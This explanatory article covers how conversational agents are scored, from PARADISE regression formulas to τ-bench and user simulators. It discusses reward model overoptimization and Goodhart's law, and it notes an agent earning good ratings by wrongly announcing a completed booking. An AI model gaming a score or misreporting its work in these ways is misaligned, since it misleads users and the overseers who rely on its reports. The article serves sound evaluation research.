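# Single scores and multiple criteria in the evaluation of conversational agents

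## How conversations are scored, and how optimising a score goes wrong

A conversational agent is a program that holds a dialogue with a person. Some agents are built to complete a task, such as changing a booking or answering a question about a bill, and others hold a conversation for its own sake. These purposes call for different criteria. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019), in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, note that a task-oriented agent should reach the user's goal in as few exchanges as possible, whereas designers of social agents usually want long conversations. Even within one task, an agent can be correct without being pleasant, or the reverse. Developers nevertheless often sum up an agent's conversations in a single score, which they use to compare or train agents.

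The main reason is that studies with real users are expensive and take preparation. They are also hard to repeat. Deriu and colleagues say that an evaluation method should run automatically, give the same result each time, agree with human judgements, distinguish between agents and show which features account for the differences. They found no method that did all of this. Much of the work they reviewed tried either to predict human judges' ratings or to imitate users' behaviour. Both approaches are still used, now with a language model as the judge or the user.

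### One conversation, three scores

Suppose an airline cancels a customer's evening flight. The customer writes to the airline's agent and asks for a seat on another flight that leaves before 22:00 that night, at no extra charge. The agent verifies the customer's identity, looks up the booking, finds a seat on a 20:40 flight, waives the fee and moves the booking.

An automatic check compares this result with the expected one. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents, compares a digital fingerprint of the company's database after the call with that of the correct end state. A match scores 1, and any wrong, missing or extra change scores 0. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) sets a stricter standard for customer service, under which the agent must also make every required look-up before it decides, and close or escalate the case as the policy requires.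 The conversation about the cancelled flight could meet either standard.

In another version of the conversation, the customer gets the same new seat, but the agent asks for the booking code twice and the exchange takes twenty messages instead of six. The agent lists nine flights in one paragraph, with the only suitable one in the middle. When the customer mentions a hospital visit the next morning, the agent replies with the fare rules, and two of its messages open with "As already stated". Efficiency, clarity, empathy and tone are all worse, but the database ends up in the same state, so the check returns 1 again. These four qualities can also vary separately; for example, an agent can be warm but slow, or curt but clear.

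A simulated user's rating may capture some of this. A user simulator is a program, now usually a language model, that plays the customer from a description of a person and a goal, as in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. After the conversation it can rate its satisfaction in character. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with an automatic check, for agents that operate a web browser on a user's behalf. A language model rewrote the instructions for 74 tasks in the words of four invented people, and the agents were also given the original instructions. When an agent fully completed a task for one of the invented people, it received the top rating of 5 in only 62.7% of cases, and a 3 or lower in 25.9%. With the original instructions, it received a 5 in 84.1% of cases. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since the simulator had no personal profile when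 it rated the original requests, and all the ratings came from a language model rather than from real customers.

Ratings can also be higher than the outcome justifies. Li and colleagues had simulated users judge 800 failed tasks in which the agent had to change something on a website. The users believed 56% were done, but only 27% once they saw what had changed on the site. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents, simulated callers declared their goal met on 2,072 calls, of which 1,122 (54.2%) failed the automatic check. The caller relies largely on the agent's report, so an agent that wrongly announces a new booking can earn a good rating. Sometimes the check is wrong instead. In *PersonaCUABench*, some of the invented people had asked to see a draft first, and the check marked the agent down for stopping at the draft.

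The remaining source of a score is a judge, a language model that reads the conversation and scores it against written instructions. The instructions may ask for one overall mark, a mark on each of several dimensions, or yes-or-no answers to a list of small questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls these three forms holistic, analytic and atomic rubrics. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), for example, one question is whether the agent matched the customer's tone; an agent that stays calm with a frustrated customer passes, and one that sounds scripted fails. In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the judge is instructed to give a reply 0% for general quality if it is overly long, mechanically repeats an earlier phrase, or promises something outside the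 agent's powers. A wordy reply and a false promise therefore get the same zero, so even a score for "quality" may not show what was wrong with the reply.

In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), Luo and Gao of Meta use a separate judge for each dimension and a separate layer of rules to combine the verdicts. They evaluate each conversation as a whole because some faults, such as asking for the booking code twice, do not appear in any single message.

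Judges of this kind can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the four judged metrics in *EVA-Bench*, agreement was 0.78 to 0.85 between the judge and human raters and 0.74 to 0.83 between two human raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge's errors can still hide part of a real improvement. Luo and Gao describe a judge by its net detection rate, which is the share of real faults it catches minus the share of sound conversations it wrongly flags. If a judge catches 80% of unclear conversations and wrongly flags 20% of clear ones, its rate is 0.6, and a true improvement of ten percentage points shows up as six. This holds only while the judge's error rates stay constant.

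### What a score is for

A developer who only wants to report results can list each quality separately, such as the share of cases the agent resolved and the share of customers who found it clear, and let readers weigh them. Choosing between agents is harder. Bogavelli and colleagues tested twelve voice systems and scored accuracy separately from experience, which covers the timing of replies, their conciseness and the progress of the conversation. One system passed on accuracy in 50% of trials and on experience in under 1%. Another passed on accuracy in 47% and on experience in 57%. Most buyers would probably choose the second, but they would have to decide that gaining about 56 points in experience outweighs losing three in accuracy. Four of the twelve systems were on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other system did better on one score without doing worse on the other, so the measurements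 alone don't determine which of those four is best.

An aggregation is a rule that turns several scores into one number or one ranking. The simplest is a weighted average. Bogavelli and colleagues instead require a conversation to clear a threshold on every metric, because an average can mask a serious failure on one of them. An aggregation can still conceal a lot. In their experience score, nearly all of the difference between systems came from the timing of replies.

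Training requires the same choice many times over. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, each response gets a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses with higher rewards more likely. If one reply is clearer and another is warmer, deciding which to favour requires a weighting of clarity against warmth, even if nobody has written it down. The reward may come from an automatic check, a judge with a rubric, or a reward model, which learns from people's preferences or behaviour to predict how good a response is. Typically, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one the higher number. It can then score far more responses than people could read.

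### Overfitting the evaluator

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For conversational agents, this covers two different failures. One is evaluator overfitting, in which an agent's gains on one simulator, judge or reward model do not carry over to another or to people. The other involves an omitted quality, something users value but the score does not count, which optimisation may therefore sacrifice.

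If a judge gives the airline's agent high marks for empathy whenever a message opens with an apology, training will produce apologies, and the empathy score will rise without customers feeling any better understood. This is overfitting, because the score included empathy but the judge measured it badly. If the reward is the booking check alone, the agent may stop apologising altogether, which is omission, because the reward doesn't include empathy.

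Overfitting and omission also need different tests. To find overfitting, a developer has a different judge score the conversations, or tries the agent with a different simulator or real customers, and checks whether the gain remains. This test can miss an omission, because rude conversations that pass one booking check will also pass a second. To find an omission, the developer has to measure the missing quality itself, before and after optimisation.

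The classic measurements of evaluator overfitting date from 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the researchers then optimised a language model against the proxies. They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with its highest score. Under both methods the gold score first rose with optimisation and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n the gold score followed

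R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the responses have moved from those of the original model (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions), and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and has vanished at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the logarithm of d replaces the d inside the bracket.

Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) clarified the benefit of extra data by repeating the set-up with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best attainable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By the paper's analysis, the permitted divergence from the original model should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data,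 and optimising beyond that risks doing harm.

These experiments isolate the gap between a proxy and the labels it was trained on. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up does not capture a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Qualities that the labels leave out fall into this second gap. If the people who compare responses never consider tone, a proxy that reproduces their judgements perfectly will not measure it either.

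Changing the evaluator is also a weaker test if the replacement has the same bias. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately spoiled simulated users in ten ways, for instance by instructing them to approve broken work, and then applied four existing test suites for simulators. No suite detected more than six of the ten faults. All four missed a simulated user told to favour one agent, although this favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks. *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents simulators more optimistically, as an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. Zhou and colleagues found some support for that view. Of the six simulators they compared, the one from *SimulatorArena* came closest to a reference ranking of agents, though another imitated real users more faithfully. A simulator can thus be good enough to rank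 agents and still predict customers' reactions poorly, so gains that matter should be tested on people.

### Leaving a quality out

Leaving a quality out of a score does harm when qualities compete for a limited resource. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort, such as training time or space in a short reply, to divide among resolution, clarity and empathy. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of the effort it receives, so the first units add the most, and that the customer values the sum of the three.

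| Effort (resolution / clarity / empathy) | Resolution | Clarity | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 4.5 / 4.5 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 5.24 |
| equal split | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 5.48 |
| 5 / 2.5 / 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 5.40 |
| 9 / 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.41 |
| 10 / 0 / 0 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

The equal split has the highest total, 5.48. An agent that optimises resolution alone ends in the bottom row, where resolution and the total are both 3.16. Its resolution score rises with each row, while the total rises once and then falls. Moving the last unit of effort to resolution adds 0.16 to that score and lowers clarity and empathy by a combined 1.41. The total's rise and fall looks like the curves of 2022, but resolution is measured exactly here, so a better evaluator of resolution would not change the result.

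If the score also counts clarity, the agent splits its effort evenly between resolution and clarity, and the total rises to 4.47, which is still below the optimum. Giving a quality the wrong weight does much less harm than leaving it out. If the score counts all three qualities but gives resolution double weight, the best allocation for that score is 6.67 to resolution and 1.67 to each of the other two. The total is then 5.16, about 6% below the optimum, compared with 42% below when the score counts only resolution. The exact figures depend on the square root, which makes the first bit of effort on a neglected quality very valuable.

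Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result of this kind in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They consider a machine that optimises a proxy for a person's utility. Utility depends continuously on several attributes of the world and rises with each of them, but the proxy leaves out at least one. The result also assumes that resources are limited, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a closed and bounded set.) Finally, it assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its floor. Under these assumptions, if the machine optimises the proxy for long enough, utility falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever optimisation method the machine uses.

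Their example is a recommender system in which advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being share a fixed budget. It has the same form as the effort example, and optimising any two of the four eventually lowers the total. In the effort example, the total stops falling at 3.16 because clarity and empathy cannot go below zero. It can fall further if the agent can insult customers as well as ignore their feelings.

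The theorem describes the long run and does not specify how soon the harm begins. A little optimisation of an incomplete score may well help, as the first two rows of the table show. The theorem also depends on a real trade-off between qualities. If customers give better information to an agent that they understand, training on resolution will improve clarity to some extent, even if the score leaves clarity out. Developers would need to measure a given agent to find out whether its qualities compete or support each other.

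Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their current level while the machine improves the rest. The other is to revise the proxy at intervals to include the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. This works if the machine wastes no resources and does not change the attributes too much between revisions. Both remedies are difficult in practice because someone has to know the state of attributes that the score does not record. For the airline, this would mean having people rate the tone and clarity of a sample of conversations at regular points during training, even if the reward counts only bookings.

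## PARADISE: one performance number fitted to user satisfaction

In 1995 Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two telephone agents that gave out Italian train times. Agent A confirmed what it had heard with a direct yes-or-no question. When it misheard Torino as Trento, for example, it asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milano. Agent B put the confirmation inside its next question. When it misheard Torino as Merano, it asked what time the caller wanted to leave from Merano to Milano. Agent A completed more transactions and produced fewer inappropriate or corrective utterances, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino called A the more robust agent, but they could not tell from their measurements whether success or speed mattered more.

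In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs proposed *PARADISE* (Paradigm for Dialogue System Evaluation), a way to fit one performance number to user satisfaction. They asked callers how satisfied they were, then worked out statistically which measurements accounted for the answers.

The case for a single number comes from decision theory. Someone choosing between options when objectives conflict needs a utility function, which fixes how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. In PARADISE the overall objective is user satisfaction, which depends on task success and the costs of the dialogue. The costs cover efficiency, such as call length, and quality, such as the number of misunderstandings that someone had to correct.

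### From a conversation to a number

The method starts with a table of the facts that the caller and agent have to exchange. In a simplified timetable service, the caller supplies the departure city, arrival city and part of the day, and the agent supplies the departure time. The table is the same however the agent conducts the conversation, so it does not favour either style of confirmation. An older method compared each reply with a model answer, which tied it to one style.

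Task success measures how well the facts conveyed in the conversations match the correct ones, with an allowance for chance. The measure is the kappa coefficient:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of facts that match, and P(E) is the proportion that would match by chance, estimated from how often each value occurs in the correct tables. Kappa is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a match no better than chance. In an illustration with 100 conversations per agent, agent A gets 79.5% of the facts right and agent B gets 59%. Chance agreement is 7.9%, so their kappas are 0.777 and 0.555. Correcting for chance makes different tasks comparable, since an agent can guess "morning" or "evening" correctly half the time but will rarely guess one city out of hundreds. Pooling all four facts, as here, tends to inflate kappa. For the departure city alone, A's kappa is 0.70.

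Kappa gives partial credit when some of the facts are right, but no extra credit for a better solution. The PARADISE paper concedes that an agent suggesting an express train scores the same as one suggesting a slow train.

Costs are whatever the designers want to minimise. The paper counts all utterances and, separately, repair utterances, which correct a misunderstanding. In its sample conversations, A needs 23 utterances, ten of them repairs. B needs ten utterances, and the caller's only correction counts as half a repair because it also states the time of travel.

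These measures have different scales, so PARADISE converts each one to a z-score, N(x) = (x − mean) / standard deviation. A call of 23 utterances, where the mean is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, gets −0.83. The performance of an agent is then

Performance = α N(κ) − Σ wᵢ N(cᵢ),

where the cᵢ are the costs, and α and the wᵢ are weights. Multiple linear regression supplies the weights by finding the values that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the callers' satisfaction ratings. Because every measure is a z-score, the weights are directly comparable. A measure with a weight of 0.8 shifts predicted satisfaction twice as much, per standard deviation, as one with a weight of 0.4.

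### The two timetable agents

Walker and colleagues demonstrate the method on hypothetical data for 16 callers, eight for each agent.

| Mean per call | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 6) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Kappa | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Utterances | 49.5 | 27.8 |
| Repair utterances | 27 | 10.1 |

The regression gives

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs),

which explains 92% of the variance in satisfaction. Agent A is on average 0.24 standard deviations above the mean for success and 0.69 above it for repairs. Its score is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69, or −0.44, and B's is 0.44. The difference is not quite statistically significant (p < 0.07), and the authors call it a trend.

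A would rank higher if success counted about three times as much as repairs, so the ranking depends on the weights. It also depends on the data, which are invented. In Danieli and Gerbino's real comparison, A had fewer repairs than B, but here it has almost three times as many. The example explains the calculation well, but it isn't evidence about which confirmation style callers prefer.

The same weights can score part of a conversation. In the paper's invented data, B's approach scores 0.45 and A's scores −0.28 for the part in which the agent corrects the departure city. A developer could use these scores to compare two ways of handling an error even when the agents differ in other ways. The calculation assumes that whatever predicts satisfaction with a whole call also predicts satisfaction with part of it, which the paper says needs testing.

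### Measures that overlap

The number of utterances does not appear in the final formula, although A's calls were nearly twice as long as B's. It did not significantly predict satisfaction in a first regression with all three measures, partly because its correlation with the number of repairs was 0.91. Calls with many repairs tended to be long, so length added little information once the formula included repairs. The weight on repairs may therefore include some annoyance at long calls, and the two effects cannot be separated with these data.

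Overlapping criteria can also distort a simple average. If a developer averages ten scores, and four of them (brevity, number of turns, time taken and lack of repetition) rise and fall together, whatever those four have in common gets 40% of the weight without anyone having decided that it should. Regression can avoid this double counting, but overlap makes its weights unstable. When two predictors are correlated at 0.91, the variance of each estimated weight is nearly six times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, so a second sample of callers could produce quite different weights.

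Hajdinjak and Mihelič, in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (2006), therefore recommend removing redundant predictors before the regression whenever a correlation exceeds 0.7. They also found that correlations between predictors can differ between versions of an agent. In one version of their weather service, the share of replies that gave information and the share that reported none available had a correlation of −0.8, but in the other the correlation was only moderate.

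Dropping a redundant measure does little harm when the aim is to describe calls already collected. It is riskier when a developer then optimises an agent against the formula. The agent might learn to prevent misunderstandings by giving very long explanations. Length and repairs would then no longer rise and fall together, and because a formula that counts only repairs omits length, the score would rise even if the calls became tedious.

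### What the formula assumes

PARADISE has two advantages over a score with hand-chosen weights: its weights are explicit, so people can argue about them, and they come from the opinions of people who used the agent. Once a developer has fitted the weights, the formula can also predict satisfaction with new calls without another survey, and in this respect it is an early and very small reward model.

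Because the terms are added, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another. Given the weights and spread of the invented data, twelve fewer repairs compensate for a fall in kappa from 1 to about a third. A smooth call with most of the facts wrong can therefore score as well as a laborious call with all of them right. The thresholds in *EVA-Bench* rule out such trade-offs. Walker and colleagues chose addition because success and costs seemed to contribute independently to satisfaction. They acknowledge that later data might require a different form, such as one with interaction terms, where the effect of one measure depends on the level of another.

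The regression also produces one set of weights for all users. A commuter in a hurry may dislike a confirmation question that would reassure a nervous first-time caller, and the fitted weights may suit neither.

The satisfaction score is usually a sum of survey answers. In the survey that AT&T used with its real agents, callers answered eight or nine questions, such as whether the agent understood them, whether the pace was right and whether they would use it again, and the researchers added up the answers. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite Kate Hone and Robert Graham, who argued in 2000 that such a total is meaningful only if all the questions measure the same thing. Hajdinjak and Mihelič suggest adding up only the answers that concern the part of the agent under study. PARADISE estimates the weights of the predictors from data, but the survey answers it predicts still have equal weights that nobody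 has tested. The survey also had no question about whether the agent was polite or sympathetic, so those qualities can affect the formula only if they influence the other answers.

Finally, weights fitted to one agent may not suit another. Walker and colleagues warn about this and recommend repeating the procedure over many tasks and dialogue strategies to find out which factors generalize.

### Tests on real systems

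In *Developing and Testing General Models of Spoken Dialogue System Performance*, Walker, Kamm and Boland (2000) fitted models to some of the calls from two real agents and tested them on other calls. The models generalised well across the two agents.

A larger trial came from Communicator, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In June 2000 volunteers made 662 calls to nine travel-planning systems. Walker, Passonneau and Boland, in *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Darpa Communicator Spoken Dialogue Systems*, found that the strongest predictor of satisfaction was whether the caller had completed the assigned trip. This measure, the length of the call, the accuracy of speech recognition and the length of the system's turns together explained 37% of the variance in satisfaction. The figure rose to 42% when they added measures of what the system was doing in each utterance,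 such as asking for a date or confirming a detail.

Explicit confirmation had a positive weight, which favours the style of agent A, but these systems used it sparingly, usually to check all the details together before a search. Longer system turns also went with higher satisfaction. The researchers suspected that long turns were the ones that presented flights, and so a sign of progress. To test this, they took turn length out of the model, but the amount of flight information did not become a significant predictor and the fit got worse, so they could not explain the effect. Training an agent on this formula would reward longer turns without any evidence that callers like them.

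The following year, frequent travellers made 1,242 calls to eight of the systems in a six-month trial. In *DARPA Communicator Evaluation*, Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues compared the fitted weights for the two years.

| Predictor of satisfaction | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Length of call | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Sentences recognised correctly (2000) or wrongly (2001) | 0.21 | −0.17 |
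| Length of system turns, in time (2000) or words (2001) | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Caller and system talking at once | – | −0.15 |
| Words per caller turn | – | 0.04 |
| Variance explained | 38% | 27% |

The four factors from 2000 were also the four most important in 2001, but their weights changed. If a redesign raised completion by half a standard deviation and lengthened calls by a whole one, the score would rise by 0.07 with the 2000 weights and fall by 0.28 with the 2001 weights. The researchers suggest that length may have become more important because completion had improved overall. The trials also differed in their callers, tasks and some of their measures, so it is hard to say how much callers' priorities had changed.

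Hajdinjak and Mihelič's two experiments produced formulas for overall satisfaction with no predictor in common. In both experiments, a person did the speech understanding, to keep recognition errors out of the results. The same person also managed the dialogue in the first experiment, which had 76 users, while a program managed it in the second, which had 68. The first formula relied mainly on how often the service had no data to offer, and the second on how often it checked earlier information, on kappa and on the time taken. The first explained 58% of the variance and the second 26%. Before the researchers removed about a tenth of the data as outliers, the figures were 44% and 18%.

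In *Parameters for Quantifying the Interaction with Spoken Dialogue Telephone Services*, Möller tested whether a longer list of measures would better predict users' judgements. Twenty-four people used a voice-controlled smart home, again with a person in place of the speech recogniser, and rated it on 37 statements. None of the 64 measures taken from the calls correlated above about 0.6 with any judgement. The best combination explained about 46% of the variance, and models restricted to five measures similar to AT&T's explained between 2% and 31%. Möller concluded that such models cannot replace asking users.

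Part of even this predictive power comes from predicting one user opinion from another. Möller's five-measure models always predicted better when "task success" meant the user's own judgment of it rather than an expert's, and the two judgments correlated very weakly. A user who believes the task went well will probably also report being satisfied. A formula that relies on users' judgments of success also includes their mistakes about whether the agent did what they asked.

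Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues (2021) report in *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* that researchers still often use PARADISE as a baseline. They also observe that designers of task-oriented systems concentrate on resolving the task and may ignore other qualities of the conversation.

### The formula as a training reward

Around 2000 Marilyn Walker, the first author of PARADISE, used a formula of this kind to train an agent. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* explains why the simpler rewards seemed inadequate. Effort depends on the task, and satisfaction alone doesn't measure whether the system helped the user complete it. Task completion alone could not distinguish the strategies being compared, because users could finish the tasks with any of them.

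The agent, called ELVIS, read people their email over the telephone. It could lead the conversation with narrow questions or leave the initiative to the caller. It also had three ways of summarising a folder and three ways of handling a request that matched several messages. For training, 73 people made three calls each while ELVIS chose among these options at random. Regression on the resulting 219 calls gave

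Performance = 0.27 N(completion) + 0.54 N(recognition) − 0.09 N(interruptions) + 0.15 N(rejections),

which explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and 38% on average in calls held out from the fitting. Completion is the caller's own report. Recognition is a score for how much of the caller's speech ELVIS understood, interruptions are the caller's, and a rejection is a turn in which ELVIS said that it had not understood. Taken literally, the last term rewards the agent for failing to understand people. Walker calculated the recognition score partly from rejections, so the two measures overlap, and the odd sign may be a product of that overlap.

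Each call received its performance score as a reward at the end. The algorithm then worked backwards to estimate the value of each earlier choice:

U(a, s) = Σ M(s′ | s, a) · max U(a′, s′).

Here U(a, s) is the value of choosing option a in situation s, and M is the probability, estimated from the recorded calls, that this choice leads to situation s′. The maximum assumes that the agent chooses the best option a′ from then on. Walker reduced the dialogue to 18 situations, which still allowed 1,062,882 policies. Under the learned policy, the agent led the conversation, read the first matching message at once, and varied its summaries with the stage of the call. Walker fixed one summary style for the test, however, because ELVIS would not normally know how far a caller's task had progressed.

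Six new users then made 18 calls to the trained agent.

| Mean per call | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Caller reports completion | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Interruptions by the caller | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Rejections | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Length in seconds | 312 | 369 |
| Caller's turns | 20.0 | 25.8 |

Satisfaction, as reported by callers rather than predicted by the formula, rose significantly (p = 0.047). Calls also became about 18% longer, which the reward did not penalise because it did not include length. Since callers were still more satisfied, the omission did no visible harm in this small test.

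It is less clear that the reward explains the gain. Of its four terms, only completion clearly improved. Recognition barely changed, rejections stayed at about 5% of turns, and interruptions became more frequent although the formula penalised them. Callers may have interrupted more because ELVIS read a message aloud before they had asked for that particular one. Walker notes that this strategy has little downside only because callers can interrupt it.

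The comparison was also an easy one, because the training calls averaged over randomly chosen strategies. Training calls in which ELVIS led the conversation scored 28.9 for satisfaction, against 25.0 for those that left the initiative to the caller. A designer could have obtained part of the gain without reinforcement learning by having ELVIS lead every conversation. All the callers were new to ELVIS, and Walker expects that preferences may change with experience, in which case the reward would have to change as well.

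## The τ-bench customer-service test, repeated with 451 people

Unlike PARADISE, which needs a survey of callers to produce scores, τ-bench needs no people. In this test for customer-service agents, which the company Sierra released in 2024, a language model plays the customer and a program decides whether the agent passed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran the test with people as the customers and asked them afterwards what they thought of the agent.

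### What counts as a pass

τ-bench has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. For each task the simulated customer receives a brief that the agent cannot see. In one retail brief, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Lost in Simulation*, the customer wants to swap a desk lamp for the cheapest one available, put any price difference on a gift card, and find out how much money is coming back. The agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, which are functions that look up or change records in the company's database.

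To pass, the agent must leave the database exactly as the answer key specifies, as in *EVA-Bench*, and its messages must include any information the task requires, such as the refund amount. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Because an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, developers also report pass^k, an estimate of the chance that an agent would pass the same task in all k attempts.

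When the company's policy forbids what the customer wants, the correct response is a refusal, which leaves the database unchanged. Under the rule, an agent that says nothing can therefore earn the same reward as one that courteously explains the refusal. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

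### People in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read a brief describing a customer, chatted as that customer with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and ended the conversation when the task seemed finished. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers also ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same agent. Twenty-seven were general-purpose language models, and the other four were models fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human.

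After each conversation, the participant answered eight questions with fixed options.

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| Did the agent complete the task? | no, because of a policy that the agent clearly explained; no, it failed; partially; yes; fully, beyond expectations |
| How efficient was it? | very inefficient; somewhat inefficient; about right; very efficient |
| How many clarifying questions did it ask? | too few; about right; too many |
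| How much effort did they take to answer? | low; medium; high |
| Did it feel human-like? | no; partially; yes |
| How smooth was the interaction during clarification? | not smooth; OK; smooth; excellent |
| Overall performance | 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) |
| Would you use it again for a similar problem? | absolutely no; no; maybe; yes; absolutely yes |

Two open questions followed, on examples of what the agent did and ways to improve it. Three of the eight fixed questions concern efficiency or effort, but none is about whether the agent was clear, polite or sympathetic. The survey therefore covers much more than the pass mark but omits several qualities a customer might care about.

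The researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the person had played the role properly and answered the survey thoughtfully. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered good. One of its criteria was whether the answers reflected the conversation, so it may have rejected some sincere opinions that didn't match its own reading of the conversation. If so, people and language models disagree more than the remaining answers show.

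### Politer, more forthcoming customers

Zhou and colleagues compared behaviour by counting words and patterns in the customers' messages. These figures are for GPT-4o, one of the 31 simulators.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness marker, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
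| Change approach, for instance by offering an email address instead | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and a postcode, and needed eight messages to finish the task. GPT-4o wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order and the refund method in a single message, thanked the agent and finished in three messages. In an airline task where the agent pulled up the wrong booking, the participant twice replied "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and moved on to adding bags. These conversations were picked as illustrations, so they do not show how common such differences are.

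Simulators also volunteer more information than people do. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, included 4.8 names, numbers and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that receives all the information it needs at the start has less need to ask good questions.

The evidence that simulators complain less is weaker. The researchers counted accusations and signs of frustration across all messages, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Newer simulators may even push back more than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's position, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator running on GPT-6 Luna did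 so after 27.1% of both. It reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50% of challenges, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 after 13.5%. These were open-ended chats rather than customer service, but the rates differ enough that developers should measure pushback for each simulator.

The agent passed 63.6% of the time when people played the customers. Most general-purpose simulators produced a higher pass rate, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues say that simulators create an "easy mode" by cooperating through the agent's errors and supplying information early. That is plausible, but simulators may also follow their briefs more accurately than people do. The four fine-tuned simulators produced pass rates below the human figure, which the researchers attribute to trouble with complicated instructions.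 Human participants could have the same trouble if they skim a brief about a flight they don't actually want.

Seshadri and colleagues found signs of this when they repeated some of the retail tasks with people. They read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The user alone was at fault in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. The agent alone was at fault in 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. Some of the 14-point difference in pass rates probably comes from participants' mistakes rather than bad temper. Either way, an agent trained against such a simulator would get little practice with customers who are brief, vague or mistaken.

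Better instructions for the simulator have not solved the problem so far. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors, and tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. However, messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and signs of emotion became rarer. Pass rates with the simulator also moved further from those with people.

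### More generous ratings

A simulated customer can also fill in the survey. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's answers in detail because it agreed with people about as much as the average simulator did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on human-likeness and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, but 0.15 points lower on task completion.

These differences are on scales of different lengths. Human-likeness has three options, so 1.11 points is about 55% of the distance from "no" to "yes". On the five-option question about reuse, 0.83 points is 21% of the range. The overall score was too high by 18% of its range, or about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5.1's ratings of task completion were close to the human ratings, so it could judge fairly well whether the agent had done the job. But it greatly overestimated how well the agent came across to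 the person using it.

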